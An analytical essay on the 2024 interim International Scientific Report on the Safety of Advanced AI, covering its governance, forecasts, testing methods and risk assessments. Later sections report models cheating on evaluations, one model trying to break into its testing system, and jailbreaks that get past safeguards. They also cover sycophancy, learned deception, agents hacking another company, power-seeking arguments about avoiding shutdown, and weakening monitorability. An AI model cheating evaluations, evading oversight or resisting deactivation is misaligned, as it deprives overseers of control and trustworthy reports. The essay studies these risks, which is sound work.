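# The Interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (May 2024)

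## The mandate, the authors and the rules, November 2023 to May 2024

The UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) surveys research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how far technical methods can reduce that harm. It appeared on 17 May 2024, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit. Its Chair was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Its 75 contributors included nominees of 30 countries, the European Union (EU) and the United Nations (UN).

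Researchers disagreed about how fast AI would advance and how dangerous it was, and before the interim report governments had no common summary of the evidence to argue from. The report contains no new findings and mattered mostly because of who took part, including nominees from both China and the United States. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published three months later, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) judged it the biggest step yet towards a worldwide understanding of the dangers, though they also made several criticisms. Their assessment was not fully independent, because Kwan Yee Ng, one of the paper's 24 authors, had also helped to write the interim report.

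### The Bletchley mandate

The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, which brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The summit was about frontier AI, which the hosts defined as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a fragmented and incomplete understanding of such models as one problem raised before and during the meeting.

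On the second day the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *Statement by the Chair on 2 November 2023* (2023) sets out the terms. Bengio would chair the work and the UK would supply a secretariat. The report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for more, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. It had to come out before the next summit, about six months later.

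The writers could run no experiments of their own, so where nobody had studied a question they could only record the gap, and they recorded many. On policy they were stricter than the mandate required. They were barred from making recommendations but could still have described regulatory options neutrally. Instead, they left policy interventions out of their discussion of how to reduce risk. Bengio (2024), in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, explained that the absence of recommendations was "as requested". Governments could still fairly read one sentence in the conclusion as advice, because in it the writers appeal to the precautionary principle and call for urgent work towards agreement, with more money and effort for studying the risks and dealing with them.

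### From frontier AI to general-purpose AI

By May 2024 the subject had a new name, general-purpose AI. The interim report's introduction defines an AI model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so. The report distinguishes a model, which is the mathematical core of an application, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components into something people can use. GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app is a system built on it. A system counts as general-purpose if it is built on a general-purpose model or on a specialised model derived from one. A legal research tool built on an adapted version of GPT-4 would therefore be in scope, even though it does only one job.

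The change of name from "frontier AI" made little difference to the scope. The interim report concentrates on general-purpose AI at least as capable as the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, which is close to what the Bletchley hosts had meant by frontier AI.

Narrow AI, which does a single task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess, falls outside the scope. General-purpose AI is a much weaker idea than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The border between general-purpose and narrow AI is less clear than the definitions suggest. A model can count as general-purpose if it has breadth within one field, such as structural biology, and the report lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose. Yet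 when it discusses biological misuse, it treats programs that redesign proteins as narrow tools. Bengio conceded in a closing note that the variety of AI makes it hard to define any part of it precisely, and promised a more exact boundary in the next report.

The writers said they left out narrow AI for lack of time, though they acknowledged that it can cause car crashes and biased hiring decisions. They still used evidence about it in places, particularly on bias. They left military uses, including lethal autonomous weapons, to other forums. They left out chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse because they found too little scientific work to assess it, so their discussion of how science could be misused for weapons is about biology.

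The report also does not give a full account of AI's benefits. Pouget and colleagues considered this a limitation, because many countries and companies care at least as much about the benefits as about the risks. They also objected that general-purpose AI is a small part of AI as a whole, and that recommendation algorithms and facial recognition already have large effects on societies.

### Writers, advisers and panel

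Sixteen people wrote the text, with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, as lead writer. Most worked at universities or research institutes. Others came from organisations such as Mozilla, where Deborah Raji worked, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing power and data. Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Montreal institute to which Bengio also belongs, coordinated the science. His title is "Scientific Coordinator" in the original document and "Scientific Lead" in the web version of the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024).

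The writers had 26 senior advisers with differing views. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has warned for years that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and is sceptical of forecasts of catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who contributed before joining the US AI Safety Institute, is known for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, writes about democratic control of technology. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang came from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

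Governments were represented on the Expert Advisory Panel, which had 32 members, one each for 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The Bletchley statement lists 29 countries as present. New Zealand is the thirtieth, and the statement had allowed for "other partner countries". The Chair, the writers, the senior advisers and the panel add up to 75, which seems to exclude Mindermann.

Governments interpreted "expert" in different ways. India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, and South Korea nominated Kyoung Mu Lee, a professor at Seoul National University. The United States nominated Saif Khan, an adviser at the Department of Commerce. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists France's nominee, Guillaume Avrin, as the country's national coordinator for AI, and Türkiye's, Ahmet Halit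 Hatip, as a ministry's director general for EU and foreign relations. The UK chose its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, and Japan chose an executive, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Professors on such a panel can speak freely, while serving officials presumably have to consider their government's position. Readers can't tell from the list of names in which capacity a member made a given comment.

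### The rules of 1 February 2024

The UK government announced the panel on 1 February 2024, along with a new title for the project and a short set of rules. These rules are the principles and procedures for the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Each country nominates a panel member. The Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, with advice from the Secretariat. The panel should meet at least twice for each report, with the Chair presiding. It also gives feedback on drafts, and the Secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

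When members disagree, Bengio, as Chair, and the Secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides, even against a government's nominee. The panel then sees a near-final version, and the rules entitle any member who still disagrees to have the differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Bengio also has the last word on the report's scope, the writing group's membership and the content, down to the wording.

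The panel's role under the rules was to advise, but public descriptions made it sound stronger. In the UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio promised that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing". The official publication page for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* credits the panel with overseeing the work. Those involved said the panel's advice had some influence. Bengio wrote that the panel first shaped the scope and later commented on the full draft. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's nominee, was glad that the text included major suggestions he had made, according to the UK government's launch press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*.

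One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was Ireland's nominee, used the right to dissent. Both entries on the "Differing views" page near the end of the interim report are his. He first objected that the report's tone was "excessively negative". The report states that the future of AI is open, but Seoighe thought its language could give policymakers the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever they did, which would weaken its effect on them.

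In the second entry, Seoighe asked that later editions assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and consider regulatory remedies alongside technical ones. Seoighe also asked for a discussion of human rights assessments done before developers build and deploy AI systems, and called the lack of this discussion a significant omission.

Seoighe was a critic who supported the project. Before publication, Seoighe had told the Business Post that it would be crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate (*UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*). In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe described the panel role as that of a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, so others may have shared the objections. The silence of the other 31 members is harder to interpret, because the rules let them object but never asked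 them to sign, and a disclaimer at the front separates the text from the views of every individual and government involved. Some may have agreed with the whole report, and others may have seen little point in publicly disputing an interim version.

### The comparison with the climate panel

Both the UK government and Bengio named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration for the report. The IPCC, which the UN set up in 1988, assesses research on climate change. Like the report, it aims to inform policy without prescribing it, but it gives governments far more power over the text.

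IPCC scientists write long reports, each with a short summary for policymakers. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), member governments approve the summary line by line, in discussion with the scientists who drafted it, but "accept" the full report without discussing individual lines. After acceptance, the authors may change the full report only to make minor corrections or to keep it consistent with the summary. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments also agree the scope and outline of each report and nominate possible authors before the writing starts. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies once the report is finished.

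Bengio's panel had no power to approve the report, and the UK rules do not require comments to be published. Outsiders can read what Seoighe objected to but cannot find out what the American or Chinese member asked for, or what Bengio turned down.

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to disown the findings later, and Pouget and colleagues credit it with carrying IPCC conclusions directly into national and international policy. But they say the whole process is slow, taking five to seven years with 195 member states, compared with six months for the interim report. They also cite accusations that the IPCC has been too optimistic about the effects of climate change for the sake of political compromise. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly expected an AI equivalent to face pressure from developers with commercial reasons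 to present the risks of their own systems conservatively.

The quicker model was probably the only workable one in 2024 for a field that changes within months. Its weakness is that no government endorsed any of the text. Rishi Bommasani, one of the 16 writers, argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that the report series gathers and synthesises evidence, and that forming a scientific consensus is a separate job which no institution yet does for AI policy. IPCC authors, by contrast, meet repeatedly to reach reasoned agreement, and where they cannot, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to a scale of likelihood. The UK rules did not require such precision, and the interim report often uses vaguer phrases such as "some experts believe".

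### How independent was it?

Bengio wrote in the foreword that the UK government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists, and the executive summary says the experts had "full discretion" over the content. But the government was close to the work at every stage. It commissioned the report and chose Bengio as Chair. *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, in The Logic, mentions that he was already an adviser to both the Canadian and the UK governments. The UK government also held the copyright and, as Pouget and colleagues point out, drew up the procedures on its own.

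The Secretariat was based in the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new government body for testing advanced models and doing safety research. On its web page *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, AISI describes itself as the report's coordinator. The Secretariat's duties included advising Bengio on whom to appoint, managing the edits after the panel had commented, and suggesting how to suit the text to a policy audience. Its one named member from Mila was Benjamin Prud'homme. In the acknowledgements, the Secretariat thanks five UK-based organisations, including AISI, for comments and other help.

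There is no public evidence that officials changed a finding. The rules gave Bengio authority over the wording more than three months before publication. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah about the January 2025 report, DSIT, the UK science department, described its role as commissioning the work and giving "operational support". But these assurances come from the people who ran the project, and nobody else can check them without the drafts and comments. The UK's influence is easier to see in the brief than in the findings. The government had asked for a report that focused on capabilities and risks, gave less attention to benefits and made no recommendations, and the scientists had discretion within those limits. Seoighe's complaint about tone was partly about the brief.

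Bengio was more cautious about companies than about the host government. He excluded private-sector representatives from the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, and instead invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the next report. The exclusion did not apply to the panel, where Kitano of Sony sat as Japan's nominee.

### What counted as a source

Company research came in by another door. AI researchers often publish without waiting for peer review, in which other scientists vet a paper beforehand, and the writers did not confine themselves to papers that had passed it. They undertook to cite only high-quality sources and listed six criteria:

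- an original contribution that advances the field
- thorough and accurate use of the existing literature
- discussion of possible objections in good faith
- a clear description of the methods, with a critical look at the choice of them
- open acknowledgement of the limits of those methods
- influence in the scientific community

Read literally, these criteria would exclude much of what the writers cite. The first dozen references include a survey of other people's research, Midjourney's user documentation and a Meta page promoting its Llama 3 model. The two company pages are cited only to show that the products exist, which is harmless, but they hardly discuss objections in good faith. The last criterion is also a poor fit for a fast-moving field, since a paper from the previous month has had no time to become influential. Bommasani's looser description is probably closer to what happened,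 which is that the writers used their own judgement of a source's originality, impact and openness about its methods. The IPCC also admits some literature without peer review, so its practice differs from this report's only in degree.

In the reference list, the writers put an asterisk beside anything published by an AI company and any preprint (a paper released before peer review) with at least half its authors at such a company. Ten of the first twelve references have one. Most of these are the companies' own accounts of their models, and often there was little else to cite. The project had no way to use confidential company data, as Pouget and colleagues noted, so the writers depended heavily on what developers chose to publish about the most advanced models. Bengio acknowledged that the next report should sometimes be more explicit about how compelling a piece of research is.

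## What the report said about capabilities, future progress and testing

The interim report said most experts agreed that general-purpose AI in May 2024 could help programmers and write short programs, hold a fluent conversation over several turns, and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. Most also agreed that it could not do useful robotic tasks such as housework, reliably avoid false statements, or develop "entirely novel complex ideas".

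In its detailed account, the UK government's report paired each skill with a weakness. Models had learned a vast number of facts from the internet but did not recall them consistently. They could create new text and images, but they also made up citations and biographies, which researchers call hallucination. Claude 3 came close to graduate-level experts on questions in biology, physics and chemistry, although its underlying design has theoretical limits on problems that require combining many steps. In one experiment, 25 software characters running on ChatGPT inhabited a virtual town and behaved in some respects like people, yet models of this kind could not effectively control a physical robot.

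### Why capabilities were hard to measure

AI researchers have no accepted definition of a capability and cannot observe one directly. They observe how a system responds to particular prompts and infer from many such cases what it can do. These inferences are often wrong. Tests can underestimate a model because people keep finding better ways to use it after its release. Language models, for example, solved more problems once users told them to "think step-by-step". Giving a model tools, such as a web browser, also lets it do things it cannot do alone. Tests can overestimate a model that does well on the test questions but fails on slightly different ones.

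The list of abilities was fair for its date but soon became outdated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from AISI (now the AI Security Institute), reports that by December 2026 developers were increasingly deploying AI as agents that work through long, multi-step tasks, well beyond writing short programs.

Mathematics is the best check on the phrase about novel ideas. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. The problem is one of seven that each have a million-dollar prize. *After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on the problem, calling the solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

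Three more results followed within weeks, which the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) listed on 20 November in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that such a breakdown can happen with no outside force acting on the fluid, and with Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the related Euler equations. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to generate a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. All three proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

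These proofs are complex, but it is less clear how novel their ideas are. Tao noted that the November Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that mathematicians had expected to work, which is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. The Riemann proof is enormous and exists only as computer code, and when Tao wrote, mathematicians had barely begun to extract its strategy. A proof can also solve a problem without supplying ideas that others can use. On 3 September, before any of these results, Tao (2026) had warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. But few human proofs are "entirely novel" either. The sentence in the interim report was out of date within two and a half years as a practical guide to what AI could not do.

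### Scaling and the forecast for the end of 2026

The writers attributed most of the recent progress to scaling. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Every prediction costs arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers had been buying more of this arithmetic each year, feeding in more text and finding methods that got more out of both. For leading models, the writers estimated these yearly rates of growth:

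- training compute: 4x
- size of the training dataset: 2.5x
- algorithmic efficiency, meaning performance for a given amount of compute: 1.5x to 3x

The range for algorithmic efficiency is wide partly because the rate of improvement differs between fields. In image classification, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. In language modelling it halved roughly every eight months, a gain of about 2.8x a year. Hardware efficiency rose more slowly, by about 1.3x a year, so the growth in compute came mainly from companies spending more money on more chips.

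Developers had reason to spend, because researchers had found "scaling laws". As a model grows and trains on more data, its error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve, and its average score on broad tests tends to rise. The report cautioned that these laws are patterns in past data, with no mathematical guarantee that they will hold for much larger models.

The report projected that if trends in compute and efficiency continued, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with 40x to 100x more compute than the most compute-intensive models of 2023, using methods 3x to 20x more efficient. Both ranges roughly follow from three years of compound growth.

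| | Growth per year | Growth over three years | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x | 64x | 40x to 100x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5x to 3x | about 3.4x to 27x | 3x to 20x |

The top of the efficiency range is a little lower than simple compounding would give, and the report mentions possible diminishing returns. Multiplying the two forecasts gives the equivalent of 120x to 2,000x more compute with 2023 methods.

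Whether the compute forecast came true depends on the starting point. According to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 50 times the 10²⁵ FLOP used for Inflection-2, the largest 2023 run with a published compute figure, and is within the forecast range. But companies did not disclose the compute behind models such as GPT-4, and the interim report elsewhere implies that the frontier models of the day used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From that starting point, the increase is about 17 times, which is below the range.

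Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Three years at 5x gives 125x, which is more than the report forecast. A training run larger than Grok 4's may well have taken place without Epoch knowing its size. The forecast was therefore probably about right, though the public record can't confirm it. Epoch's data are also not independent of the report, since one of the report's writers, Tamay Besiroglu, worked at Epoch and its chart of training compute came from there.

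There is also no good check on the efficiency forecast. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, but the forecast was about training efficiency.

### What might have stopped the growth

The report named four possible bottlenecks: data, chips, energy and capital. Some researchers expected high-quality text from the internet to run short by 2030. Developers could make up for this by training on the same text several times, and four passes were worth nearly as much as four times the data. They could also use AI-generated text, at the risk of amplifying its faults, or other kinds of data, such as computer code. Training on code improved performance on ordinary language tasks by about as much as doubling the text.

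Chips were scarce, and a new factory takes three to five years to build. AI would need at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, roughly what Austria or Finland uses. The largest technology companies had enough cash to scale up their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times, but the writers thought further growth might be harder to finance.

None of these had halted the growth by late 2026. The report had cited a data centre with a 960-megawatt power supply as enough for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI has since put a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at about 1.1 gigawatts, with capital costs of $35 billion. By November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. Frontier developers could also expand without waiting for new factories, because the leading ones together still used less than half of the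 world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

The report does not list one limit that may matter sooner, the length of training runs. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier models will reach that length around 2027. Growth in compute could then slow unless developers use more chips to make up the difference.

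### The dispute over pace

Even if everyone had accepted the compute forecast, they would have disagreed about what the extra compute would achieve. Some researchers saw the progress up to 2024 as a real improvement in understanding and reasoning. They pointed to rising scores on tests such as MATH, which measures mathematical problem-solving. GPT-4 at first got 42.5% right, and later work with the same model raised this to 84.3%, close to the score of expert humans. These researchers thought that much more compute, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could lead to systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks.

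Sceptics held that deep learning, the method behind all these models, lacks essential parts of intelligence and that more compute would not supply them. They listed causal reasoning, the ability to form abstractions from a few examples, common sense, and flexible "world models" that predict what will happen in unfamiliar situations. They cited the odd ways in which models fail. For example, a model that has learned the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" cannot automatically say who the ninth chancellor was. Failures like this suggest that high scores come partly from memorised patterns. If the sceptics were right, further progress would have to wait for conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and might take many years.

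The interim report said the two views may be compatible, since a model can reason worse than most people and still reason better than the previous model. It also said that progress could come without larger training runs or a breakthrough, because developers can cheaply improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or getting it to reason in a structured way. Some of these techniques raised scores as much as a 5x to 20x increase in training compute would have.

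According to the executive summary, some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". The interim report did not assign probabilities to these views or say how many experts held each. The rules allowed such loose wording, and there was a case for it, because there was no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress and a number would have looked more exact than the evidence. But a minister deciding how urgently to act could not tell whether most of the field or only a few people expected a slowdown. "Possible or likely" is especially unhelpful, because it covers everything from a remote chance to a near certainty.

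Progress did not slow down. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, describes an "extraordinary pace of development", and the mathematical proofs came after it. Developers also changed their methods, so this doesn't show that scaling alone was enough. Models now commonly write out long chains of reasoning before they act, but this extends techniques that the interim report had already listed in 2024. It is hard to see such reasoning as the break with deep learning that the sceptics thought necessary, so the evidence since then favours the optimists about scaling.

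### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Scaling laws predict average performance much better than they predict any one skill. The report described many cases in which larger models could do something that smaller ones could not, and the change was sometimes abrupt. Language models beyond a certain size, for instance, could add large numbers accurately when prompted to work step by step. Researchers call such abilities "emergent". These abilities matter for safety because a dangerous one might also appear without warning.

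Other researchers replied that the jump may come from how the ability is scored. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of a sum right to earn a mark. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, it will get only about 11% of the sums right. At 95% per digit, it will get about 60% right. The score jumps even though the underlying skill has improved steadily. Scoring each digit separately would have made the improvement look gradual and easier to foresee.

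The report left open how far in advance anyone could predict a new ability. The point about scoring offers limited reassurance, because often only complete success matters in practice, as with a program that either runs or doesn't. To get early warning, a tester must also already know which ability to watch for and how to measure its parts. Some skills got worse as models grew. Larger models were more likely to recite a well-known phrase when asked to give it a new ending, although some declines of this kind may reverse in still larger models.

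### What testing could establish

Plans for governing AI usually assume that someone can find out what a system can do. The interim report described existing testing methods as useful but unable to give strong assurances against most harms. It called tests "spot checks". A tester tries a system on some inputs, and good results on those don't guarantee good results on others.

Most testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a score. Some models had accidentally been trained on the answers, so they scored well without having the skill. Some benchmarks contained wrong answers or too few questions to support a conclusion. Comparisons with people were often weak. For ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, the "human performance" figure came from a single graduate student. The interim report's own chart of AI overtaking humans includes ImageNet, so the human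 line on that chart warrants some caution.

Red-teaming is more flexible, because people attack a system and adapt their methods to what they find. But developers did most of it themselves, and their teams missed many "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safety rules. Developers still miss jailbreaks, although attackers now have to work harder to find them. The government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

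Auditors look beyond a model's answers to how its developer built it. By examining public training datasets, researchers had found copyrighted work, hate speech and images of child abuse. Companies often kept their data private, however, and the writers distinguished three levels of access that an outsider might have:

- black-box access, which allows an auditor to put questions to the model and read the answers
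- white-box access, which opens up the model's internal numbers and makes stronger attacks and deeper analysis possible
- outside-the-box access, which covers the data, documents and decisions behind the model

Companies often withheld the access and information needed for a rigorous audit. The report mentioned proposals to change this, such as legal protection for independent testers and secure facilities where auditors could study a model in full without being able to leak it.

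In May 2024 the interim report described several governments as "beginning to build capacity" for such work. The UK, at least, has since done so, and AISI now routinely tests frontier models before release. But the models have become harder to test. AISI has caught them trying to cheat in evaluations, and treats its counts as minimums because its detection method can miss cases. In one cybersecurity test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system.

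The interim report also raised the concern that test conditions differ from real ones, so good behaviour in a test might not carry over. According to AISI, developers still have no way to guarantee good behaviour, and some systems have recently acted in ways nobody intended, in one case while AISI was testing them.

Testers also rely on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, and this too is becoming less dependable. For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and examined how auditing and monitoring might get harder. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

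### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a neural network do, which offers another way to study a model if its behaviour is an unreliable guide. The interim report described the field as being at an early stage. Its methods had helped to find some faults, but different methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same output, and some gave convincing explanations that turned out to be wrong. Researchers had no objective standard for checking an explanation. On many practical tasks the tools did no better than simpler techniques, and none could support a formal guarantee about how a model would behave.

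Two leading research groups have since lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. In 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had long hoped to understand models fully by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret, but it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

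Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Lindsey argues that this is one reason it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

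## What the report said about risks and safeguards

The UK government's interim report defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. Malicious use covers intentional harm, such as fraud. Malfunctions cause unintended harm because a system is faulty or its users misunderstand it. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the spread of the technology through society.

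The report gave no probabilities for these risks because its writers considered the methods for assessing them too immature for good quantitative analysis. Instead, it graded risks by the strength of the evidence, from "relatively well-evidenced" harms to ones that some experts thought might occur in the coming years. For completeness, it also included some risks that the evidence suggested might not yet be serious.

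This grading reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. Strong evidence shows that a harm already happens, but not how bad it could become. Weak evidence can mean that a danger is small or that hardly anyone has studied it. The report noted that researchers had "scarcely" assessed future large-scale threats from AI-assisted weapons.

### Malicious use

The best-documented harms were scams and fake sexual images. Language models can write fluent, personalised messages that trick people into giving up passwords, and voice cloning lets a fraudster pose as a relative. The report cites a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" in a sample of email accounts in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. The figure comes from company research, and only the timing links it to ChatGPT. People also use AI to make pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos)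 of others without their consent, sometimes to blackmail them or to abuse a former partner.

The effect of AI on public opinion was more disputed. In one study, an AI system tried over three turns of dialogue to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Their reported belief fell by 15–20%, and the effect lasted for up to two months. The AI was used to correct false beliefs in this case, but the writers worried that the same skill could be used to deceive people.

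A second study found that AI debated as persuasively as people did, but neither this nor the earlier result shows that AI could swing an election. Researchers had little evidence that large disinformation campaigns work, with or without AI. Making fake content may also be easier than getting many people to see it, in which case better fakes would change little. The report also described a subtler danger called the "liar's dividend", which is that once fakes are common, a politician can dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated.

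The interim report found that models could solve basic security exercises and break into a highly insecure website by themselves, but seemed unable to carry out longer hacking operations that needed planning. It found no "substantial evidence" that AI could automate sophisticated tasks in a way that would favour attackers over defenders.

This judgement now looks wrong. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems without a human directing the individual steps. Criminals have changed their methods more gradually. On 3 November the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that Horne gave this warning because attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses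 on a huge scale, not because AI had led to new kinds of attack.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers who combined software built for security testers with cheap open models. The agency found that the weaknesses they exploited were not new and thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

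Even that assessment may already be out of date. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. This came after two models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

The report was more perceptive about defence. It predicted that AI would help defenders find and fix flaws, but warned that attackers could still get into systems whose owners had not yet installed the fixes. By autumn 2026 the Linux kernel project was patching more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and the NCSC was most worried about organisations that neglected basic security measures.

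The report assessed the risk of AI helping people make biological weapons by measuring uplift, meaning how much better a person does a harmful task with AI than with existing tools such as internet search. The few studies had mixed results and gave no clear evidence that models at the time helped more than the internet did. These studies covered only access to information, and nobody had studied whether AI helps with practical laboratory work, which has historically required specialised skill.

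The 2024 report could say that nobody had clearly shown a danger. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a later edition in the same series, was less reassuring. It noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This doesn't prove that the models provide such help.

### Malfunctions and loss of control

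Some malfunctions happen because people overestimate what a product can do. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Its ranking fell substantially when researchers changed the test conditions or compared it with people who had passed at the first attempt. Meanwhile, some lawyers used the model and faced severe professional consequences when it produced inaccurate citations.

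The evidence for bias was stronger, and the problem remained unsolved. The report cited AI systems that disadvantaged people by race, gender, age or disability, including in hiring and healthcare, though much of this evidence came from narrow AI. Training data that is mostly English and Western makes models less reliable for people with other languages and cultures.

The interim report gave far more space to loss of control, in which people can no longer meaningfully constrain an AI system even when it is clearly causing harm. The concern goes back to Alan Turing and other computing pioneers. It applies mainly to AI agents, because they pursue goals on their own.

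One argument for taking the risk of losing control of AI seriously is based on how developers train models. They can't write down exactly what they want, so they reward something measurable that roughly matches it, and a system can score well in ways they never intended. For example, chatbots often shift their stated views towards the user's, regardless of the truth, because people rate agreement highly. More capable systems can find more such loopholes. But better training tools had made some recent models easier to control than older ones, so the report left open whether control would get harder or easier.

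A second argument is mathematical. Researchers have shown that many idealised agents, if they plan well enough, would gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid deactivation, because these actions help with almost any goal. As a toy example, suppose an agent could end up in any of ten situations and is switched on in nine of them. If its goal is to reach one of the ten, chosen at random, staying on serves that goal nine times out of ten.

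Results about randomly chosen goals may have little bearing on real systems, because developers have substantial influence over the goals a model learns. Philosophers had also argued that a random goal does not imply all of these behaviours. The interim report found only weak support for power-seeking under more realistic conditions, from one mathematical result and some early experiments. But it cited cases in which AI systems had learned, unprompted, to create false beliefs in others because it helped them reach a goal.

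People could also hand control to AI systems. Companies may automate decisions because it is cheaper, and people who come to rely on an AI agent are less able to oversee it. The report raised particular concern about delegation in government, the armed forces and the courts. It added that even an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

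Experts broadly agreed that the systems of May 2024 posed no significant risk of this kind, because they were not capable enough. About future systems the report describes three positions:

- loss of control is implausible
- it is likely
- it is unlikely, but so severe that it deserves attention anyway

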